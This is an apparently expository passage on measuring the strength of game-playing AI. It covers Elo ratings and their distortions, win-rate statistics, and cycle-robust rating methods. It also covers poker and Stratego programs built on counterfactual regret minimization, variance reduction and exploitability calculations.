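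Strong players had months to study an opponent that never changed and whose games were all public, and one of them, Mithraaaa, played it 256 times. This is somewhat reassuring, because if a simple trick worked every time, one of these players might well have found it. However, they were playing ordinary ranked games at half a second per move, and a program could search for weaknesses over millions of games.

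Straka and colleagues did not train a league with the same computing power for comparison. Their result shows that a league is unnecessary for beating the best humans at this game, but not whether one would have made the agent stronger or harder to exploit. An earlier agent for the same game, zero v3, received extra rewards for gaining territory and troops because self-play without them had led to an overly aggressive, exploitable strategy.

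More direct evidence comes from games small enough for researchers to calculate exploitability. Straka and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Rudolph and colleagues, *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*. It found that carefully tuned self-play with a simple bonus for varied moves matched or outperformed fictitious play, response oracles and regret minimization, the main method behind strong poker programs. It is not yet clear whether this holds in a game as large as Generals.io.

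## Ratings and win rates as measures of strength

Strong self-play programs soon run out of human opponents who can test them, so developers measure them against other programs. They usually report a win rate from one match or a rating calculated from many.

The standard rating system is the one Arpad Elo designed for chess. It gives each player a single number R and predicts a player's expected score from the difference between two ratings, with a draw counting as half a win:

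expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

| A's rating lead | A's expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 14 | 52% |
| 35 | 55% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |
| 800 | 99% |

After each game, A's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where K is a constant such as 16 or 32. With K at 32, beating an opponent rated 200 points higher earns 24 points, while beating one rated 200 points lower earns 8. The predictions depend only on differences between ratings, so a single rating means nothing until someone fixes at least one player's rating.

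### Cycles and copies

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99% of the time. If every pair plays equally often, each player scores 50% overall. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proves that Elo ratings settle where each player's predicted total score equals its actual total. Here that happens when all three ratings are equal, so Elo wrongly predicts an even contest for every pairing.

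As with the average-result ratings described earlier, adding copies of C raises B's rating and lowers A's.

| Copies of C in the pool | A's rating | B's rating | Each C's rating | B's predicted score against A | B's actual score against A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 1% |
| 2 | −90 | +90 | 0 | 74% | 1% |
| 10 | −368 | +368 | 0 | 99% | 1% |

A developer who saves many similar versions of one program can cause this distortion by accident.

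Real programs can form cycles too. Balduzzi and colleagues tested Elo on results from eight Go programs, seven of them versions of AlphaGo. Earlier research had shown that three of the eight formed a cycle. A version of AlphaGo using the value network won 70% of its games against one using the policy network. The policy-network version won every game against Zen, a rival program, and Zen won 60% of its games against the value-network version. Elo ratings predicted the wrong favourite in two of these three pairings.

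Ratings can also drift when a whole type of program leaves the pool. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, suspected that this had happened on CGOS, a server where Go programs play each other. In *CGOS source on github* (2021), he expected a new version of his program to get a much lower rating than an older version, despite being stronger. Older programs that used Monte Carlo search without neural networks had mostly disappeared from the server. They used to beat the weak program GNU Go easily and lose easily to neural networks. He thought this had raised the networks' ratings more than direct games against GNU Go could, but he had not yet tested the explanation. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found that the ratings of unchanged agents could vary significantly with the set of agents tested, and warned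 against comparing Elo figures across papers.

Elo can rank players in the wrong order even when there is no cycle. Bertrand and colleagues describe a family of three-player games in which the first player usually beats both others and the second usually beats the third. Suppose the first player wins 55% of its games against each opponent, while the second wins 95% against the third. The second player has the higher total score, so Elo rates it about 77 points above the first and predicts that it will win 61% of their games, when it actually wins 45%.

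Their alternative gives each player a strength u and a consistency v:

chance that i beats j = 1 / (1 + e^(−vᵢvⱼ(uᵢ − uⱼ)))

Consistency makes a player more likely both to beat weaker opponents and to lose to stronger ones. Chess engines seem to differ in consistency. In *Leela doesn't obey well the Elo curve set by regular engines*, Laskos noticed that Leela Chess Zero did worse against weaker engines than its rating predicted, often because it failed to win winning positions.

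Bertrand and colleagues hid 20% of the results in tables from many games, and their method generally predicted the hidden results better than Elo did, with the largest gains in cyclic games such as Blotto. However, it has to fit twice as many numbers as Elo, so it can fit noise, and it may not produce a clear ranking if the results are mainly cyclic.

### Why self-play ratings run high

The easiest way to test a new version of a program during training is to play it against the previous version. Leela Zero, an open-source Go program modelled on AlphaGo Zero, calculated its ratings by adding up the gains from these matches. According to a forum thread, *How strong is leela zero actually?*, the project's website showed a rating of about 15,000, compared with about 5,000 for AlphaGo Zero. One commenter guessed that Leela Zero was around the level of AlphaGo Master, which was weaker than AlphaGo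 Zero. The raw numbers were not comparable because the two scales had different starting points, and adding up the gains also inflated Leela Zero's rating.

A new version learns from games against closely related versions and may improve partly by exploiting habits that only they share. Its rating then rises as if it had become stronger in general. The rock-paper-scissors learner described earlier beat its predecessor every time, so its rating would climb forever.

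Promotion tests such as AlphaGo Zero's, which required a network to win more than 55% of 400 games, add to the inflation because passing raises the rating but failing doesn't lower it. A network exactly as strong as its opponent would pass about 2% of the time by luck, and a rating based on that match would place it at least 35 points higher. A network with a true win rate of 53% is 21 points stronger than its opponent, but if it passed, it would also gain at least 35.

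A contributor to the forum thread *LZ's progression* points out that the rating graph would rise even if a bug made the program play randomly with every network. Another replies that this rise would be negligible. Under AlphaGo Zero's test, a hundred challengers of equal strength would add only about 70 points to the rating, so overestimates of small real gains probably inflate ratings more.

A post in *What is the Elo scale used by Leela Zero?* illustrates rating inflation with rounded figures. ELF OpenGo won about 85% of its games against Leela Zero's version 144, which corresponds to a 300-point lead. Version 150 was rated 230 points higher than version 144, so ELF should have scored only about 60% against it, but ELF won 80%. Measured against ELF, Leela Zero had gained about 60 points, roughly a quarter of the 230-point rise in its rating.

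*SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) reports experiments with Leela Zero adapted to a 7-by-7 board. Matches between non-consecutive networks easily produced cycles of three or more. However, the paper notes that the full-size Leela Zero did get stronger against fixed opponents and much older versions. Its real improvement was smaller than the inflated ratings implied.

Testing against more opponents gives a better measure of strength. The project's follow-up, *SAI* (2019), played matches between a wider range of networks and fitted all the ratings together. *Analysis of Hyper-Parameters for Small Games* (2020) found a final round-robin tournament more informative than the ratings calculated during training. *ShuttleArena* (2026) also published the full table of win rates from a badminton simulation. Later versions usually beat earlier ones, but the table showed exceptions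 that a single rating would hide.

### How many games a win rate needs

Even a match between the right opponents gives only an estimate of a player's chance of winning. If that chance is p in each game and there are no draws, the standard error of the player's win rate over n independent games is √(p(1 − p)/n). The measured rate falls within 1.96 standard errors of p about 95% of the time.

| Games | 95% margin around a 50% win rate |
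|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 percentage points |
| 400 | ±4.9 |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 |
| 2,401 | ±2.0 |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 |

A measured win rate of 52% differs significantly from 50% at the usual 95% level only after about 2,400 games. Even with that many games, a test will miss the difference about half the time if the player's true win rate is 52%, because the measured rate will fall below 52% about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting the difference takes about 4,900 games. If two programs are compared by playing each against the same third opponent, each program needs about 9,800 games for the same chance, because both win rates contain random error.

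A perfect record also gives an imprecise estimate of strength. Taken literally, AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 result against AlphaGo Lee corresponds to an infinite Elo lead. But a player with less than a 97% chance of winning each game would have had less than a 5% chance of winning all 100. The match therefore supports a lead of at least 600 points but sets no upper limit.

### Draws, openings and search budget

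Draws reduce the random error because a half-point is close to the average score. If w is the share of wins, d the share of draws and s the average score over n games, the standard error is √((w + d/4 − s²)/n).

*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) tested three late training checkpoints in 100-game matches against Stockfish 13. In matches where the checkpoints had a larger search budget, Stockfish did too.

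| Checkpoint | Score with 64 searches per move | Score with 400 searches per move |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 31.0% | 51.5% |
| 960 | 31.5% | 52.0% |
| 1020 | 33.0% | 44.0% |

With 400 searches, checkpoint 960 had 33 wins, 38 draws and 29 losses. The draws lower the standard error of its score from 5.0 to 3.9 percentage points. Even so, the apparent fall from 52% to 44% is only about 1.4 times the standard error of the difference, and the rise in the other column is even less certain. The paper concludes only that training had diminishing returns.

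Draws also make the stronger player's lead look smaller. AlphaZero's score of 57% in the 2018 match against Stockfish corresponds to a lead of about 52 Elo points, although it won 96% of the games that had a winner. The gap between the same two programs could be larger at a faster time limit or from sharper openings simply because fewer games would be drawn.

Programs that always choose their top-rated move can play the same game repeatedly, so a match may contain less evidence than its length suggests. One tester in *LZ's progression* confirmed that some games in his large matches were duplicates. A common remedy is to start from many openings and play each one twice, swapping colours for the second game, as *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* did with 50 openings.

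A rating also depends on the program's search budget. Wu rated ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero with the same number of positions searched per move, and warned that this unfairly favoured Leela Zero, whose final network had twice as many blocks of layers as ELF's and so needed more computation per position. Equal thinking time on the same hardware would have removed that advantage, though the result would then depend on how well each program suited the hardware.

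### Ratings that allow for cycles

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging to stop copies of an agent from distorting the ratings. It treats the table of match results as a game in which two players each choose an agent. The payoff is the log-odds that one player's agent beats the other's, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of winning. This is 0 for an even match and 4.6 for a 99% favourite. The method finds the game's Nash equilibrium, or the most evenly spread one if there are several. An agent's rating is its average log-odds against agents drawn from that equilibrium.

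In the earlier cycle, the equilibrium gives A, B and C a weight of one third each, and all three are rated 0. If a second C joins, the two copies split C's third and every rating stays at 0. In a fully transitive pool, the equilibrium contains only the best agent, or the agents tied for best, so the ratings measure performance against the best.

Nash averaging assumes a two-player zero-sum game and needs a result for every pair, so ten agents require 45 matches. The ratings can also jump after a small change in the data, so a few games between two agents could decide where a third ranks. In one example, A beats B, B beats C, and C has a shrinking edge over A. All three stay tied at 0 until C's edge disappears. A then becomes the only agent in the equilibrium, and B's rating drops suddenly to −1.5.

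*α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) replaces the equilibrium with a model of evolution. Everyone in a population uses the same agent until one member switches to another at random. Members then tend to copy whoever scores better, until the new agent either spreads to everyone or disappears. An agent's rating is the share of time the population spends using it in the long run.

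The parameter α controls how strongly members favour the better-scoring strategy. With 50 members, α at 0.1 and payoffs of +1 and −1, a single paper player takes over a population of rock players about 18% of the time, compared with 2% for a newcomer with no advantage. In the long run, the population spends a third of its time on each of rock, paper and scissors.

α-Rank also works for games with more than two players or without a zero-sum payoff, where computing a Nash equilibrium can be intractable. But the number of combinations it must consider multiplies with each added player, and users have to try increasing values of α until the ranking settles. It does not solve the problem of copies either. In the cycle above, a second C gives A two ways to lose its place, so with a large α the shares become 20% for A, 40% for B and 20% for each C.

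In *Deviation Ratings*, Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced what they describe as the first rating method that works for any number of players and any payoffs and can't be distorted by adding copies of a strategy. They use a coarse correlated equilibrium, a random plan that assigns everyone a strategy such that no player would gain on average by always using one fixed strategy instead. Among these plans, they look for those in which players would lose the most by ignoring the plan. A strategy's rating is the average change in payoff from always using it instead of following the plan, so the highest possible rating is 0.

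Computers can find these ratings by solving a series of linear programs, a standard type of optimization problem, but the table of payoffs still grows rapidly with the number of players. In two-player zero-sum games such as Go and chess, the ratings match those from Nash averaging apart from a constant. The ratings also tend to produce ties at the top. In 2024 test results for language models, four models tied for first because each was best at different tasks.

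Voting methods are another option. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) treats each task as a voter that ranks the agents. Scores from different tasks then don't need a common scale, but Marris and colleagues note that ranking discards the size of each difference in score. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) still lists Elo, voting and game-theoretic methods as alternatives, and none has replaced the others.

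All of these methods rate players only against others in the pool. If the pool contains only rock and scissors, they rank rock first, and more games between the two would not reveal that paper beats rock. The same problem occurs in Go, where FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go* describes an opponent, absent from ordinary rating pools, that wins games against superhuman programs.

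## Poker: learning from chance results and hidden cards

A rules engine scores a hand of poker as exactly as a game of Go, but one hand is far weaker evidence of who played better. A player can make every decision correctly and still lose when the last card helps the opponent. Researchers measure poker results in mbb, thousandths of the big blind, which is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand. A player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb per hand, and professionals consider a lead of 50 mbb per hand sizable. In games with fixed bet sizes, a player who is better by 10 mbb per hand needs more than a million hands to be 95% sure of finishing ahead, according to Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (2007).

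Hidden cards add a second difficulty, because the value of a decision depends on what the player would have done with other cards. A bet with a strong hand earns extra only if the opponent calls, and a sensible opponent calls only because the player sometimes bets with a weak hand too.

### A poker game with three cards

Kuhn poker, which Harold Kuhn published in 1950, is small enough to show this exactly. The deck is a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives one card, which the opponent can't see. The first player then checks or bets one more chip. There are five possible betting sequences in total.

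| Betting | Result |
|---|---|
| Check, check | The higher card wins 1 chip |
| Check, bet, fold | The second player wins 1 |
| Check, bet, call | The higher card wins 2 |
| Bet, fold | The first player wins 1 |
| Bet, call | The higher card wins 2 |

An information set is a group of positions that the player to move can't tell apart, so the player must use the same policy in all of them. In Kuhn poker, for example, a second player who holds the queen and faces a bet can't tell whether the first player has the jack or the king, so those two positions form one information set. The game has 24 decision positions, which form 12 information sets of two positions each.

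If the second player holds the queen and faces a bet, calling wins 2 chips against the jack and loses 2 against the king, while folding always loses 1. If the first player always bets the king, calling is better only if the first player also bluffs with the jack more than a third of the time. If the first player never bluffs, the second player has no reason to call with the queen, so betting the king wins nothing extra against it. In equilibrium, the first player bets the jack a third as often as the king, and the second player calls with the queen a third of the time.

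### Counterfactual regret minimization

Zinkevich and colleagues introduced the method behind most of the strong poker programs, counterfactual regret minimization (CFR). A program plays both sides over many rounds and keeps a running total, called regret, for every action in every information set. The total records how much better the player would have done by always taking that action there:

R(I, a) = Σ π(I) × [u(I, a) − u(I)], summed over all rounds so far

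- u(I) is the player's expected result from information set I if both players follow their current policies.
- u(I, a) is the expected result if the player takes action a there and then follows its policy.
- π(I) is the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices lead to I, assuming that the player tries to get there. The word "counterfactual" refers to this assumption.

The program then sets its next policy by regret matching. It chooses each action with probability proportional to that action's regret, counting negative regrets as zero. If no regret is positive, it chooses among the actions with equal probability.

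The table tracks the second player's decision when it holds the queen and faces a bet. The first player always bets with the king, and its choices with the jack are made up for the example.

| Round | First player bets the jack | Second player calls | Value of calling | Value of folding | π(I) | Total regret, calling | Total regret, folding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 0 | −1 | 1/3 | +1/6 | −1/6 |
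| 2 | 0% | 100% | −2 | −1 | 1/6 | +1/6 | 0 |
| 3 | 0% | 100% | −2 | −1 | 1/6 | +1/6 | +1/6 |
| 4 | 0% | 50% | −2 | −1 | 1/6 | +1/12 | +1/4 |
| 5 | | 25% | | | | | |

In round 1, calling is worth 0 and the current policy is worth −1/2, so the regret for calling rises by 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. Once the bluffs stop, the regret for folding rises too, and by round 5 the second player calls only a quarter of the time.

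The program calculates these numbers rather than counting wins. It knows both policies and the rules, so it can compute the expected result over every card the opponent might hold. AlphaGo Zero had to estimate such values from one finished game at a time. For larger games, Zinkevich and colleagues dealt random cards in each round but still worked through every possible betting sequence, and later versions use random sampling for more of the game.

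The policies can keep swinging from round to round, but in a two-player zero-sum game the average policy approaches equilibrium, as in fictitious play. To see why, suppose the first player won an average of v per hand, and neither player could have done better by more than ε per hand with any single fixed policy.

1. No policy earns the first player more than v + ε against the second player's average policy.
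2. By the same argument for the second player, whose gains are the first player's losses, the first player's average policy earns at least v − ε against any opponent.
3. When the two average policies meet, neither player can therefore gain more than 2ε by switching.

Zinkevich and colleagues prove that reducing the regret in each information set separately also reduces the regret for the whole game. Their upper bound on ε is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, so halving the bound takes four times as many rounds.

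### From fixed bets to no-limit hold'em

In Texas hold'em, each player has two private cards and shares five public ones, which the dealer reveals in three stages with betting in between. The two-player version is called heads-up. In limit hold'em the bets have fixed sizes, and in no-limit a player can bet any amount up to all their chips.

In 2007, Zinkevich and colleagues could not run CFR on the whole of heads-up limit hold'em, so they grouped similar hands. This technique, called abstraction, cut the game from about 10¹⁸ states to 1.6 × 10¹². Two billion rounds of CFR then took less than 14 days on four processors. In 2015, the University of Alberta's Cepheus used a version of CFR to solve the game to within a very small error without grouping hands. The evidence is a calculation of Cepheus's exploitability rather than a match against people.

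No-limit hold'em has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, and programs reduced these to about 10¹⁴ abstract ones. One such program, Claudico, lost to four professionals in 2015 by an average of 91 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand.

*DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) runs CFR each time it has to act, rather than storing a policy for the whole game. It solves only the next part of the hand and uses a neural network's estimates for everything further ahead. The researchers trained the main networks on about 11 million random poker situations that they had solved with CFR, so DeepStack learned from calculated values rather than from the results of games between two copies of itself.

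The search needs more information than the cards on the table. DeepStack tracks its range, meaning the probability that it would have reached this point with each possible pair of private cards. It also tracks a limit on what the opponent should be able to earn with each possible pair. From these it can compute a new policy for the rest of the hand that is consistent with how it has already played. Moravčík and colleagues prove that the resulting strategy approaches an equilibrium as the network's errors shrink and the number of CFR rounds grows. In practice they considered only a few bet sizes, so that each decision took under five seconds, but the proof does not hold under this restriction.

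Libratus, built by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm at Carnegie Mellon University, still relied on abstraction early in a hand but recalculated its policy in detail near the end. *Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games* notes that a sampled form of counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) produced Libratus's initial policy.

| Program | Match | Opponents | Hands | Margin per hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
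| Claudico | 2015 | 4 professionals | 80,000 | −91 mbb |
| DeepStack | 2016 | 33 professionals | 44,852 | +492 mbb |
| Libratus | 2017 | 4 heads-up specialists | 120,000 | +147 mbb |

DeepStack's margin was more than four standard deviations above zero, and Libratus's was nearly four. The larger margin does not show that DeepStack was the stronger program, because the two programs faced different opponents. DeepStack's were self-described professionals, and 22 of the 33 dropped out before playing the 3,000 hands the researchers had asked for. Against the 11 who finished, DeepStack won by an estimated 394 mbb, and it beat ten of them by a statistically significant amount.

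Libratus faced a harder test. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026) reports that the match lasted 20 days and had a prize pool of $200,000. Dharna and colleagues quote an interview in which Brown said that the professionals received a log every evening of all the cards Libratus had held that day. Players normally see only about a third of an opponent's hands. The professionals still found no way to win, which is some evidence that Libratus had no easily discovered weakness. Libratus also often bet many times the size of the pot, which experts had associated with bad players. Such overbets have since become much more common in high-stakes games.

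All these programs aim for equilibrium, so they don't adapt to a weak opponent's mistakes. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a poker agent against a varied pool of flawed players and let it take earlier hands into account. The agent learned to exploit weak opponents, including some unlike those in training, and did no worse against equilibrium play.

### Taking the luck out of a match

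Claudico lost by a huge margin by professional standards, yet even after 80,000 hands the result was only borderline statistically significant. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) presents a method for drawing firmer conclusions from fewer hands. The method requires a rough estimate of each situation's value and the exact policy of at least one player, usually the program.

If the program receives cards worth 300 mbb more than an average deal, AIVAT subtracts 300 mbb from the hand's result. It makes the same kind of correction for the public cards and for the program's own random choices. For example, if the program calls half the time and folds half the time, and calling is worth 100 mbb more, AIVAT subtracts 50 mbb when the program calls and adds 50 mbb when it folds.

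AIVAT also averages over all the hands the program could have held after the same betting, weighting each by its probability under the program's policy. This is valid because the opponent couldn't see the program's cards and would have acted the same way whichever cards the program held.

Burch and colleagues prove that AIVAT's corrections average out to zero even if the value estimates are wrong, so a player can't gain by playing to suit the method. With poor estimates, AIVAT just removes less of the noise. In tests on no-limit hold'em with crude estimates, it reduced the standard deviation by 68%, which cuts the number of hands needed by a factor of about ten.

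In DeepStack's match the reduction was 85%. The corrected margin was 486 mbb, almost the same as the raw 492, but more than 20 standard deviations above zero instead of four. With the correction, 3,000 hands were enough to judge each opponent individually.

### Why search needs beliefs

AlphaZero's search looks some moves ahead and gives the position it reaches a single estimated value. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) uses a modified version of rock-paper-scissors to show why this fails when information is hidden. The winner gets 2 points instead of 1 whenever either player chooses scissors. In equilibrium, each player chooses rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%.

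Against an opponent who plays this way, each of the three moves is worth exactly 0. A search that looks one move ahead therefore finds three equal values and can't derive the 40, 40 and 20 split from them. The value of rock depends on how often the first player chooses it. A first player who always chose rock would still average 0 against this opponent, but would lose every time if the second player switched to paper.

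Their solution is to search over beliefs as well as moves. It treats poker as a game in which players can't look at their own cards. On each turn, the player announces how likely they would be to take each action with each possible hand, and a referee who can see the cards picks an action using the probabilities for the player's actual hand. Both players can then update their estimates of who holds what. This game is strategically the same as the original, but both players have the same information, so each situation has a definite value.

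Brown and colleagues call such a situation a public belief state. In Kuhn poker, suppose the first player always bets the king, bets the jack a third of the time and never bets the queen. After a check, an observer who has seen no cards should assign a 60% probability to the first player having the queen and 40% to the jack. The public belief state consists of the check, these probabilities and similar ones for the second player's card. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that if a network is given only the betting, the position it has to evaluate has no well-defined value.

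Their program, ReBeL, learns to value public belief states through self-play. It runs CFR on the next few moves, using its network to estimate the values of belief states beyond them, and trains the network on the values that CFR calculates. It then moves to one of the belief states at the edge of the search and repeats the process until the hand ends. In games without hidden information, ReBeL becomes similar to AlphaZero. DeepStack had used the same kind of value network but trained it on random situations. When Brown and colleagues tried random beliefs in a simplified form of hold'em, with much less expert help in choosing them than DeepStack had, the network learned nothing useful.

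ReBeL beat Dong Kim, who had done best of the four professionals against Libratus, by 165 mbb per hand over 7,500 hands. The standard deviation was 69 even after AIVAT reduced the variance, so the result is good evidence that ReBeL was stronger than Kim but a poor estimate of the margin. ReBeL also used less poker knowledge than earlier programs.

### Pluribus and the loss of the guarantee

The proof that average policies reach equilibrium depends on there being two players, with one's gains equal to the other's losses. In six-player poker, a player's loss may go to any of five opponents, and low regret no longer implies that the players' separate average policies form an equilibrium. Even an exact equilibrium would protect a player less than in the two-player game, because two opponents who change policy together can cost a third player money.

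Brown and Sandholm's Pluribus played six-player no-limit hold'em. As with Libratus, sampled counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) produced an initial policy, and a search improved it during play. Where the search stopped looking ahead, it modeled each player as choosing among several ready-made policies for the rest of the hand, so Pluribus's plans depended less on a single guess about the opponents.

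In 2019, one copy of Pluribus played 10,000 hands at tables with five professionals and won about 48 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand, roughly two standard errors above zero after using AIVAT to reduce the variance from luck. The theory does not predict this result. It may be because poker forbids players to cooperate and most hands soon come down to two players, which makes the game closer to the two-player case than it appears from the rules. The result is evidence about ordinary play against those professionals, and does not show how Pluribus would do against opponents who worked together.

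### Stratego

ReBeL's network takes as input a probability for every hand each player might hold. Hold'em has only 1,326 possible pairs of private cards, but in the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10³³ possible ways. Players learn an enemy piece's type only when it fights one of their own, and they usually win by capturing the opponent's flag.

*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how DeepMind's DeepNash learned Stratego from scratch by self-play, without search. Its learning rule pulled the policy towards a reference policy to prevent cycling. DeepNash ranked third among human experts on Gravon, an online Stratego site, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), but the best humans were still stronger.

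In 2025, a program called Ataraxos passed them. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports that it won 15, drew 4 and lost 1 of 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. If the games had been independent, an equally strong player would have had less than a 0.03% chance of doing this well, leaving out the draws. They were not, because Niemeijer could look for weaknesses over three weeks while Ataraxos stayed the same. That probably worked against the program, which makes the result more impressive. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 games against visitors to the 2025 world championship.

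Ataraxos returns to learning from the results of finished games. During self-play, it raises the probability of decisions that led to wins. One restraint limits how much the policy can change in a single update, and another pulls it towards random play. The researchers start with large updates and a strong pull, then reduce both as training continues. When they reduced the pull too quickly, the program improved fast at first, but then its play lost variety, it stopped learning and it often became easy to exploit.

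A second network learns to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. Self-play makes this network easy to train because the true arrangement is available in every game. Before each move, Ataraxos samples possible arrangements from this network, plays out each candidate move for up to 40 turns and adjusts its policy for that one decision. The guesses are based on how Ataraxos itself plays, so they may be less accurate against people.

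The main training run took one week on 16 H100 chips, and the second network took four days on four of them. Training cost a few thousand dollars in total. The main run used 163 million games, about a thirtieth of DeepNash's total, and roughly one five-hundredth of the computation.

### Whether simple self-play is enough

Ataraxos belongs to a family called policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly to make successful actions more likely. Many researchers had assumed that such methods need help from fictitious play, response oracles or CFR to avoid cycles when information is hidden. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, suspected that earlier comparisons had simply used bad settings. They start from a method called magnetic mirror descent, which picks the new policy π that maximizes:

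expected value of π − α × KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) × KL(π, current policy)

KL measures how far one policy is from another. The first penalty keeps π close to a fixed policy ρ, often random play, and the second limits the size of each update. Ordinary policy gradient methods in reinforcement learning, such as PPO, contain similar terms.

Rudolph and colleagues tested seven methods on five games: a version of liar's dice, and four small-board versions of tic-tac-toe or Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. These games have millions of information sets but are small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. For each method and game, the researchers tried 50 settings and then reran the best five with new random seeds, for 7,000 training runs in all. The three ordinary policy gradient methods did best and were about equal. A fictitious-play method and DeepNash's learning rule sometimes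 matched them, while the response-oracle and CFR methods mostly did much worse.

Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison has limits. Four of the games are similar, they tested only one of the many methods within each rival approach, and all the runs were short. The CFR method they tested also relies on a neural network and sampled games. In the same small games, CFR with exact tables was accurate enough for them to use as the near-perfect reference player.

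Results depend heavily on a method's settings. *GARIP* (2026) compares methods on Kuhn poker and reports an exploitability of 0.54 for magnetic mirror descent with default settings, 0.30 for DeepNash's rule and 0.076 for its own method. The methods tied once each had its best settings. Researchers can't calculate exploitability in large games to guide this tuning, so the evidence there comes from matches, such as those played by Ataraxos and by Straka and colleagues' Generals.io agent. Both agents beat the best humans, though Ataraxos also searched during play.

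## Measuring the worst case: best responses and exploitability

Matches show how a poker program does against the opponents it meets. To measure its exploitability, researchers have to compute a best response to it.

Computing a best response takes much less work than solving the game. If one player's policy never changes, that player's actions are random events with known probabilities, like the deal of the cards, and only the other player has decisions to make. A program can find the best decisions in one pass through the game tree. CFR needs many rounds because both policies keep changing.

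Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, describe the standard method, which works as follows in a game with hidden cards:

1. Fix the policy under test.
2. Walk down the tree. For every card the opponent might hold, keep track of the probability that the deal and the opponent's policy would lead to this point.
3. At the end of each line of play, multiply every possible result by its probability, and add up the products for all the cases the responder can't tell apart.
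4. Work back to the start. At the responder's own turns, take the action with the highest total. At all other turns, add the values of the branches.

The responder has to choose one action for a whole information set. Choosing the best reply to each hidden card separately would give the winnings of a player who can see the opponent's cards, which would overstate exploitability.

### A player who never bluffs

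In one equilibrium of Kuhn poker, the first player always bets the king, bets the jack a third of the time and always checks the queen. If the first player checks and the second player bets, the first player folds the jack and calls with the queen two-thirds of the time. Suppose a player follows this policy except that it never bets the jack.

Each of the six possible deals has probability 1/6. The table gives the second player's expected chips per hand from each information set, already multiplied by the probability of reaching it.

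| Second player's card | First player's action | First player's possible cards | Value of checking or folding | Value of betting or calling | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Check | Queen | −3/18 | −3/18 | Either |
| Jack | Bet | King | −3/18 | −6/18 | Fold |
| Queen | Check | Jack | +3/18 | +3/18 | Either |
| Queen | Bet | King | −3/18 | −6/18 | Fold |
| King | Check | Jack or queen | +6/18 | +8/18 | Bet |
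| King | Bet | None | 0 | 0 | Either |

In the fifth row, a bet wins 1 chip against a jack, because the opponent folds, and an average of 5/3 chips against a queen, because the opponent calls two-thirds of the time. The total is 1/6 × 1 + 1/6 × 5/3 = 8/18.

The values of the best actions add up to 2/18, so the player who never bluffs loses 1/9 of a chip per hand to a best response. A perfect first player would lose 1/18, because acting first is a disadvantage in this game. The exploitability is the difference, 1/18 or about 0.056 chips per hand.

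The best response gets this extra profit by always folding the queen to a bet. An equilibrium second player calls with the queen a third of the time and wins only 1/18 per hand, the same as against perfect play. So the score of a match against an equilibrium player, however long, would not reveal that the first player never bluffs.

### Limit hold'em in a day

Heads-up limit hold'em has about 9 × 10¹⁷ states. Visiting each one once would take ten years at three billion states per second, so before 2011 nobody knew how exploitable the leading programs were. Johanson and colleagues reduced the time needed to calculate this to about a day.

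Johanson and colleagues' main change was to walk through the tree of public states, which contains only what an observer who sees no private cards would know. In each public state, the responder might hold any of up to 1,326 hands. The opponent can't see which one, so its policy is the same for all of them, and the program needs to look up the opponent's probabilities only once. They estimate that this made the calculation about 110 times faster.

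They also found a faster way to evaluate the showdown, where only the order of the hands matters. The program sorts the hands by strength and values each one from the total probability of the opponent's weaker and stronger hands. These totals change little from one hand to the next. Two players can't hold the same card, so the program also corrects for hands that share one. With this correction, the result is exact, and the method takes about an eighth of the time needed to compare every pair of hands.

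Many deals differ only in their suits. Treating equivalent deals as one made the public tree 21.5 times smaller, although this works only if the program under test also plays them the same way. The remaining work split into 24,570 independent parts of about 4.5 minutes each, which together take just over a day on 72 processors.

Johanson and colleagues applied the method to programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition, with the developers' cooperation. The table also gives each program's result against Rockhopper, the top-ranked entry.

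| Program | Exploitability, mbb per hand | Result against Rockhopper, mbb per hand |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | 135 | −3 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | 141 | −1 |
| GGValuta | 237 | −7 |
| Rockhopper | 300 | |
| GS6.IRO | 318 | −37 |
| PULPO | 399 | −9 |
| Littlerock | 422 | −77 |

Rockhopper was more than twice as exploitable as either version of Hyperborean. PULPO, one of the most exploitable programs, won a separate event that rewarded total winnings against all entrants. Its developers had accepted higher exploitability to get better results against weak opponents.

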